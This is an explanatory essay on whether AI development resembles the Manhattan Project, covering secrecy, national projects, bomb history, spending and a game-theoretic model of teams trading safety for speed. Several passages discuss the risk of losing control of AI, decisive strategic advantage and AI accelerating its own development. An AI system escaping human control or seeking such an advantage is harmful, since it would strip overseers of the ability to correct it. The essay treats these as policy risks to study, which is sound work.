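# Is AI development a new Manhattan Project? The arguments over secret national projects and public competition between companies

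## How many projects, and how much secrecy

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) now often use its name as shorthand for a national effort to build the most capable AI before a rival country does. A commission that advises the US Congress recommended such a programme in 2024, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but Gibbons wrote in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that the nuclear comparison appears to have become the dominant one.

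People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are usually asking for a single project and for secrecy. A country could have a single project without secrecy, or several projects that are each secret. The consequences of each choice depend on what the companies are building and why governments want it.

### What the companies build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, draft contracts and work on mathematics. The United States and China lead the field. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI; China has DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others. The leading American companies are closely matched. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, compared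 OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Fable led one widely used index at its maximum setting, but the leading models tied at one setting lower.

A model consists of a huge quantity of numbers, which engineers call weights. Before training, they are random and the model produces gibberish. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over a vast body of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can confirm success quickly, according to Newsroom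 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

All of this uses compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI. For at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and more compute, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Frontier training now takes many thousands of advanced chips, so governments can detect a large AI project in advance, Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

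Nearly all that expense goes into finding the right weights. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A thief would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than the owner needed to train it. So the leading American companies mostly keep the weights on machines they control and sell access to the model. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights and run them. A company can also reserve a model for its own engineers, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

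Methods are also worth stealing because they help a rival train its next model, whereas stolen weights give it a single model that will be out of date within months. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, treat protecting "algorithmic secrets" as a separate problem from protecting weights.

### Where the work is heading

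Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, though authors set different thresholds for it. Rendall and colleagues mean a system that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, which is much harder than matching an average office worker. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

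American government documents now use "superintelligence" more broadly than researchers, who mostly keep the older meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the legal definition did not change. It still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would seem to include a spam filter. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence", which on the order's definition means a race for AI of every kind.

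METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures how advanced they are by what it calls the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines this as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In recent years the time horizon has doubled roughly every four months. But Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

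*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), an update from METR, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but judgment lagged. METR staff had models design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported.

### Why armed forces care

Several military uses of AI don't require anything close to superintelligence. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the defender who patches them and the attacker who uses them to break in. An attacker might reach the systems through which a state commands its nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies collect far more intercepts and images than their analysts can read, and a model can translate, sort and flag them. AI might also help design weapons, and the usual worry is new biological agents. Autonomous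 systems, such as drones that steer or select targets without an operator, speed up fighting and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues fear that this pressure could push some states to hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

Progress in AI could also feed on itself if AI systems help engineers build better AI systems. Researchers call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion, which until recently was mostly a thought experiment. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and concluded that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident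 that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. People still direct the research. The scores were measured on Anthropic's own version of a public index, and the study covers only that company, so it doesn't show whether rivals are speeding up as much.

Many who want their country to win the race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to every rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so that its owner would get a stream of new weapons instead of one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further, writing that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes.

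Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that, between nuclear powers, the leader's AI would have to undermine the other side's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. In practice, it would have to find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

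Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that an AI that could overwhelm a country still using today's systems might not overwhelm one that is only a step behind. They add that military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that because robotics is advancing slowly, clever software may not get them built in time. For a lead to be decisive, then, progress must compound fast enough to turn a lead of months into a large gap in capability, spies must fail to close that gap, and the leader must turn software into usable force before anyone reacts. METR's finding lends some support to the first condition but not to the other two.

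### One project or many, hidden or open

The Apollo Moon programme shows that the number of projects and the degree of secrecy are separate choices. Like the bomb programme, Apollo was a single state effort. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the cost of each at roughly 0.4% of US economic output a year, or about $100 billion in today's terms. But the bomb programme was classified, military and aimed at a single use, while Apollo was civilian and public, with an educational campaign that reached schools nationwide.

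Chessen and Martell want any national AGI programme to copy Apollo. They argue that secret, militarised and highly centralised development would concentrate power in a few hands and feed public suspicion. This argument combines several objections. Openness would ease suspicion, but an open programme can still put a great deal of power in one agency, and Apollo was run by one agency. Their design would reduce that concentration of power by funding varied research and working with private firms, which affects the number of projects and has little to do with secrecy.

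Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **One project** | The Manhattan Project, a classified military programme for an atomic bomb | The Apollo programme, a civilian effort to land people on the Moon |
| **Many projects** | Models that rival AI companies train and use internally without releasing them | Models that rival AI companies put on sale, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 |

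Whether AI development is "one project" depends on the territory being considered. A national project is a programme in which one government directs or owns its country's frontier AI development. Strategists call development concentrated when one project trains the frontier models and distributed when several independent projects do. A country can concentrate its own development while the world's remains distributed. An American national project would not absorb Chinese developers, for example, so the world would still have at least two projects. The "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher analyse would try to concentrate development globally too, since its aim is unilateral American control over AI development everywhere.

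The columns are harder to separate than the rows. Anthropic belongs in both of the lower boxes because it sells Fable 5.2 and, as METR learned, also finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released. So it helps to ask what exactly an organisation is keeping secret.

A secret project might hide even its own existence, as the bomb programme tried to do. A frontier AI project would be difficult to hide while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, although Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. A single model is much easier to hide. One of the unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified, for example, dates from 2022.

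More commonly, the project is well known but its methods and weights are secret. Every company that sells access to a closed model keeps this kind of secret. Customers can find out a great deal about what the model does without learning how to build one.

An organisation might also hide what its systems can do. This is the secret most likely to mislead a government or the public about how fast AI is progressing. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models in 2026 could have made a case that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that case fails once internal models are included.

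METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that the last two kinds can be separated within one document. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore learned roughly how fast the company was moving but very little about how it was doing so. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. Both of his reasons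 may well be sincere, but either would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which was decisive.

### Four tests

Any of these arrangements has to face four tests: speed, safety, security against theft, and control over power.

Speed is the usual reason for wanting a Manhattan Project. A single project can pool the chips and researchers that rivals now divide among themselves, but it loses the pressure of competition, and secrecy stops people from learning from one another's results. Chessen and Martell, however, care most about how quickly a country puts AI to use across its economy. A project that keeps its results secret could finish first and still leave the country slow to adopt AI.

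Safety depends on whether developers can find dangerous behaviour in a system, and whether they will hold the system back when they do. The threat is race pressure, the incentive to cut precautions to avoid falling behind. A single national project would remove that pressure between companies in the same country, but might well increase it between countries. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under a US national project and under today's lightly regulated companies. They expect a national project to lower the risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists from high to low, but to raise the risk of war from middling to high. These are the judgments of two people who oppose both options. If they are roughly right, merging the companies would mostly replace some dangers with others.

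Security against theft means protecting both model weights and methods from foreign states, competitors and employees. One guarded site is easier to defend than half a dozen companies, but it is also a more valuable target, and a single breach there could give away everything. Chessen and Martell doubt that much can be kept secret in any case, given how quickly AI knowledge has spread around the world since 2017. If they are right, a government would accept all the drawbacks of secrecy and delay that spread only briefly.

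Control over power is a matter of who gives the orders and who could stop them. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons compares this to the way individual heads of frontier companies decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. A national project would move that decision from people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to the government, which already controls the military. Barnett and Scher include an authoritarian power grab among the ways such a project could fail. Legislators, courts and rival firms can check whoever is in charge only if they know roughly what the systems can do, which is a reason to worry more about hidden capabilities than about hidden weights.

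## The Manhattan Project and where the comparison with AI holds

The secrecy around the bomb began with physicists, years before the Army was involved. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, the reaction could spread from atom to atom and might power a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and asked him not to publish any results on whether it did. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* that spring anyway, reporting that each split released several neutrons. Within days two Hamburg physicists wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives.

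Szilard had more success in 1940, when he got Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite could serve in a reactor. German physicists relied on a poor measurement of their own and chose heavy water, which was very scarce, though historians disagree about how much this set them back. That year the physicist Gregory Breit also organised a voluntary scheme under which American journals held back papers on fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by researchers including Katja Grace, who concluded that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though she thought it probably helped to bring about the stricter censorship that followed.

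The absence of published research was itself a clue to the project. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, searched American journals for responses to his own work on fission and found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. His letter was not the first warning, since Soviet agents in Britain had already reported on the British programme, but he had reached his conclusion using only published journals.

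### One programme, several routes

The Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and in September gave the job to Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically the same as the rest. Engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in mass, and nobody knew which method would work at scale. Groves paid for plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that used magnets, others that pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, and later a third kind that used heat. At Hanford in Washington State he had reactors built to make plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide and DuPont ran the largest plants. By 1945 the Oak Ridge plants were passing partly enriched uranium from one to the next.

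A single project can pursue several methods if someone will pay for the duplication, as the Manhattan Project did under Groves. This weakens the argument that AI should be left to competing companies because they try different things. Chessen and Martell want a national AI programme to follow Groves's example by funding alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The programme cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, more than half of them in construction. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4% of the cost.

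Groves's rule was that people should know only what their own job required. Most workers at Oak Ridge didn't know what they were making, which helped security but made the work less safe. By Richard Feynman's account, plant staff were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them what it was. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain, and the Army had to relax its rule so that he could.

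Inside Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting where scientists from every division discussed the whole problem. When measurements in 1944 showed that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the planned design, he reorganised the laboratory within weeks around a design that used explosives to compress the plutonium. This would probably have taken longer if each group had known only its own part. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz also reviews, argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate.

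### Who knew

The Army tried to hide the project's existence, its methods and the power of the weapon. Most members of Congress approved the money as part of larger Army budgets without knowing what it was for, and the War Secretary, Henry Stimson, briefed a few of their leaders only in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, began asking about Hanford in 1943 but stopped at Stimson's request. He still knew almost nothing about the project when he became Vice-President in January 1945. Stimson mentioned the weapon to him on 12 April, hours after Roosevelt's death made him President, and gave him a full briefing almost two weeks later.

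By then Soviet intelligence had two physicists inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs had come with the British mission, and Theodore Hall was 19 when he first passed on secrets. Neither knew about the other, and American security caught neither during the war. Officials had kept the project secret from Congress much more successfully than from the Soviets. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

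Hatz reports that Toby Ord draws a lesson about AI from this. Some people propose leaving much of the work on AI safety until just before very powerful systems arrive, when a leading project could use its head start to do it properly. Ord replies that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving hardly any head start. That seems right but incomplete, because the Soviets still needed four years after Hiroshima to find uranium and build reactors, and four years would be useful to a safety team.

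### A race against nobody

Fear of a German bomb drove the scientists, many of them refugees from Nazi rule. But in June 1942, before Groves was appointed, the German leadership decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Its physicists expected to need three to four years, and the war economy was short of labour and materials. The American programme therefore deterred nothing in Germany, and it brought nuclear weapons into existence sooner. The same article accepts that American scientists were right to push for the programme in 1942, given how little they knew.

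*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, says that nobody among the Allies knew at the time that the German project was failing. This was true for most of the war, but in November 1944 an American intelligence mission, with Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific leader, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Groves wanted more certainty. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how, on 18 December, the intelligence officer Moe Berg posed as a physics graduate to get into a Zurich lecture by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist. Berg had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he seemed close to success, but heard nothing to justify it.

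The work went on regardless, because Japan was still fighting and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The money already spent was another reason to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face a relentless investigation. Because the programme was secret, its leaders had not had to justify it as it went along, which left them with a great deal to justify at the end.

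Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit for reasons of conscience. He later wrote that security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start an argument among those who stayed.

An argument did start in Chicago, where the work was mostly finished by then. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. The committee also warned that keeping the basic science secret could not prevent an arms race. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer, replied that they saw no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, but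 Groves kept it from reaching him before the bombs were dropped. Martin and Halina conclude that specialists have little say over the use of what they build. An opinion article published by Common Dreams argues instead that scientists have considerable influence and a corresponding responsibility. Each view fits a different period. Scientists got two governments interested in the bomb when nobody else understood it, but lost their influence once the Army no longer needed any one of them to build it.

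On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the Army published an account of the programme by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves had commissioned it partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss in public. It described in general terms which ways of making bomb material had worked, but left out the implosion design and most of the engineering. By then the public knew that the project existed and what the weapon could do, so the Army had only its methods left to protect. Fuchs had already passed the most important of these to the Soviet Union.

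### The product, the material and the customer

Martin and Halina argue that a crash programme could succeed because the hard science was already done and the remaining problem was narrow. They overstate this a little, since the 1944 trouble with plutonium was a scientific surprise that nearly closed off one of the project's two routes to a bomb. But the goal was clear, and the first test in July 1945 confirmed that the project had reached it. AGI has no agreed threshold, and capabilities arrive unevenly, so models are far ahead of people at some tasks and poor at others. A government racing to build AGI and its rivals could therefore all have trouble telling when it had won.

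*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) proposes judging when a crash programme is worth starting by the problem's "surface area", meaning how far it divides into known sub-problems that many people can work on at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics and still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the sub-problems were. By 1942 the sub-problems were known. States can get the timing wrong. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on what would now be called AGI, which Levin and Maas consider decades too early.

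They thought in 2020 that AI probably still needed basic discoveries, but that it might already have reached the point where more funding would bring progress, if enlarging existing models turned out to be enough. Progress since then makes the second possibility look more likely than they thought, at least for coding and mathematics. METR found weaker progress in models' judgment, which is a reason not to assume that the same holds for everything.

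The materials differ too. Uranium comes from mines, and enriching it takes large plants that inspectors can look for. People compare advanced chips to uranium because both come from few suppliers. But Hatz, summarising work by Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect, and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Fuchs could hand over a design, but the Soviet state still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors. Stolen weights are the finished product, so a leak from an AI project would do more immediate damage than a leak from Los Alamos.

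Groves had one customer, the government, which paid for everything and owned the result, so he had nothing to sell. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" for this reason. AI companies sell to the public, other businesses and armed forces, and they must keep improving the product to hold on to customers. They can't hide what their best commercial models do, because customers would then have nothing to buy. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) thinks that the time for a government monopoly has passed and that a state could not simply take over the business and keep it to itself. Groves could also draw on scientists whom the war had gathered in one country and united behind one aim. Martin and Halina doubt that any modern democracy could collect AI researchers in a remote laboratory, and suspect that many people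 who call for a Manhattan Project would be appalled to see it tried.

### The money

Spending on the bomb programme peaked at 0.4% of US output, according to Levin and Maas. Chessen and Martell use this figure, but it applies to only one year. The whole programme cost $2 billion, about a quarter of 1% of total US output from 1942 to 1945, which was roughly $820 billion. US output is now a little over $30 trillion a year, so the peak share would be more than $120 billion and the average share about $75 billion. Chessen and Martell's $100 billion is therefore a fair round number for a typical busy year. Adjusting only for inflation gives a much smaller figure. Martin and Halina, writing in 2019, put the cost of the whole programme at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars.

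Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported this total from figures that the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. The total is now somewhat low, because Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July. The $725 billion equals more than 2% of US output, about six times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year.

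The two numbers measure different things, though:

- The companies' figure covers data centres around the world, along with Amazon's warehouses and the machines behind search, advertising and ordinary cloud storage. Only part of it goes on training frontier models, and the companies don't publish how much.
- It leaves out researchers' salaries and other running costs, which the bomb figure includes. It also leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic spend themselves, but much of that is rent on data centres like these, so adding it would count some of the same machines twice.
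- It adds up four rivals who are building much the same thing. Groves's $2 billion paid for one programme.
- The firms expect their money back. The Army did not.

In 2020 Levin and Maas expected an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to be beyond the means of private companies. Six years later, a handful of companies routinely spend more than that. If the government offered $100 billion a year to speed up American AI, it would add a modest share to what the industry already spends. But it could also offer the power to merge rival efforts, and perhaps quicker permits for power stations, which the companies can't get by themselves.

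Levin and Maas also treated the lack of large-scale spending in 2020 as evidence that nobody thought AGI was close. By that reasoning, today's spending shows that investors have changed their minds, although some may just be buying shares in a profitable cloud business.

### The critics and the defenders

The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks the comparison breaks down over money. He blames today's danger on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" and repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. In the newspaper column behind that essay, Tooze objects to the White House linking its Genesis Mission for AI to the bomb programme. He thinks the link sounds grave but is comforting, because it recalls brilliant scientists serving a just war. Today's leading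 figures in AI are businessmen with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe and ask for a slower pace, people immediately suspect them of wanting rules that protect their own position.

Tooze is right that stopping AI development would hurt many more people financially than stopping the bomb programme would have, and that this gives them a reason to resist it. But state ownership removes only one of several reasons to continue. The bomb programme had no shareholders, and it continued even after its original purpose had gone. Tooze himself notes that private contractors later worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep funding nuclear weapons.

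Gibbons, writing a few days before Tooze, finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning about giving one person sole authority, whether a president or the head of a company. Some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to approve a launch, members of Congress have proposed limits on the American president's power to strike first, and most Americans dislike the present arrangement, according to polls. She also notes that a launch kills directly, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, through what malicious users do with it. In 1945 the government had a single, tightly controlled project but had not settled who could order the use of its bombs. The order that sent the first two to Japan also allowed the Air Forces to drop more as soon as they were ready, and Truman reserved the decision to himself only after Nagasaki.

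Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo model and cite nuclear power as a warning against the Manhattan Project model. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost the public's trust, partly because of its association with the bomb. They also worry that calling AI a Manhattan Project would invite China to compete in building giant projects. China is good at this, and has been adding generating capacity about five times as fast as the United States. Apollo is the better model for winning public support, but on most of the features compared above it resembles the Manhattan Project more than it resembles AI development. It had one customer and no product to sell, and the whole world could watch on television as it reached its goal.

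Most people who defend the comparison defend only part of it. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on how the Army supported the scientists by building and guarding the secret towns and handling supplies. It argues that the Army should play that role again. Private companies could still do the research with such support. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons are about talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them.

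Hatz, who read 43 studies that draw on nuclear history, argues more broadly that an analogy can be useful without being close. In her view, a policy that failed for the bomb is still a warning, and researchers can also learn from finding out why a successful one wouldn't transfer to AI. This is a good reason for researchers to study the Manhattan Project but a much weaker reason for a government to copy it, since most of the warnings in its history concern the secrecy that supporters of a new project usually ask for.

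The Manhattan Project and AI development may be most alike in their builders' motives. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they thought might destroy civilisation, and found them eerily similar to the arguments AI developers give now. The scientists of 1942 sincerely believed that Germany was racing to build a bomb, and although they were wrong, that belief was enough to start their own rush to build one.

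## A model of rival teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. It examines whether teams would be more careful if they knew how far along their rivals were. The same question applies to the scientists at Los Alamos, who for most of the war did not know how far behind the Germans were. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

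### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is its capability plus (1 − *s*), and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.9, while another has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.5. The first scores 0.9 and the second scores 1.1, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

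A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

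### Two teams that know everything

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI would be safe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore does better by winning whenever *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. So the leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1, because this is the safest level that the follower has no reason to undercut.

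With *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. When the leader chooses 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower has no reason to undercut it.

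In this case, the stronger team always wins, as it would have if both teams had taken every precaution, so neither gains anything from the lost safety.

Lower enmity helps because the follower has less to lose by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by developers to share extraordinary profits. Such a promise should work much like lowering *e*, since the losers would get something too.

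More teams make a close race more likely. If every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At *e* = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A lone team would have no reason to hurry and would choose complete safety, so the first rival adds most of the risk.

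Merging a country's AI companies would reduce the number of teams but might raise the enmity between those that remain. The paper's formula gives an average risk of 67% both for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for two teams with an enmity of 1. Merging five commercial rivals into two hostile national projects could therefore leave the average risk unchanged.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, including that a team with no capability at all can make up for it by abandoning every precaution, so they are not forecasts.

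### What the teams know

The paper varies that last assumption with a number, µ, which is the highest capability a team can have. Abandoning all precautions always adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 2, recklessness can make up for only half of the range in capability, so skill matters more. The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
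|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing. They then all choose the same safety level, the smaller of µ/(*en*) and 1. For such a team, a small cut in precautions changes who wins only if a rival happens to be just ahead, but it makes the team's AI more dangerous in every case where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to cut.

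Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, but they make clear later in the paper that this is too strong. When teams that know only their own capability also learn their rivals' capabilities, the risk stays the same in the table's first two rows, falls in the third and rises in the fourth.

This is because the danger comes from different situations. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. But a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as skill matters more. Extra rivals can then lower the risk. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces it from 3% to about 1%, because at least one of the five is usually strong. When teams know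 everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races, which remain fairly common even among strong teams.

The model's safest case may no longer apply. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to it, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies in 2026 can compare their AI systems on public tests, so they have a much better idea of how far ahead or behind they are.

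### Knowledge among rivals and openness to the public

Armstrong and colleagues call their third case "public information", meaning only that the competing teams know each other's capabilities. The model has no regulator to stop an unsafe team, no press to expose one, no staff who can object or resign, and no way for teams to use each other's safety research. Secrecy would weaken most of these checks, and the model leaves out that loss, so the finding is not an argument for secret development.

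The finding also concerns only what rivals know about each other's capabilities. A company could give a regulator its test results in confidence without telling its competitors anything. Publishing methods is also different from revealing capabilities. It would probably help followers catch up, and a smaller lead is dangerous in the model. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, and they warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

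### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this rule with one in which a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. How much a higher score helps depends on what they call decisiveness. A state with a 0.3 lead wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 82% at 5 and more than 99% at 20.

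They calculated the risk for two states with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44. The 2013 formulas put it at about 49% whether each state knows only its own capability or both. When luck also affects the outcome, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below. States that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut precautions if a small cut will settle the race, but a much weaker one if it only shifts the odds a little. As luck matters more, they therefore become careful quickly, while states that know only their own capability change more slowly. Knowing neither capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

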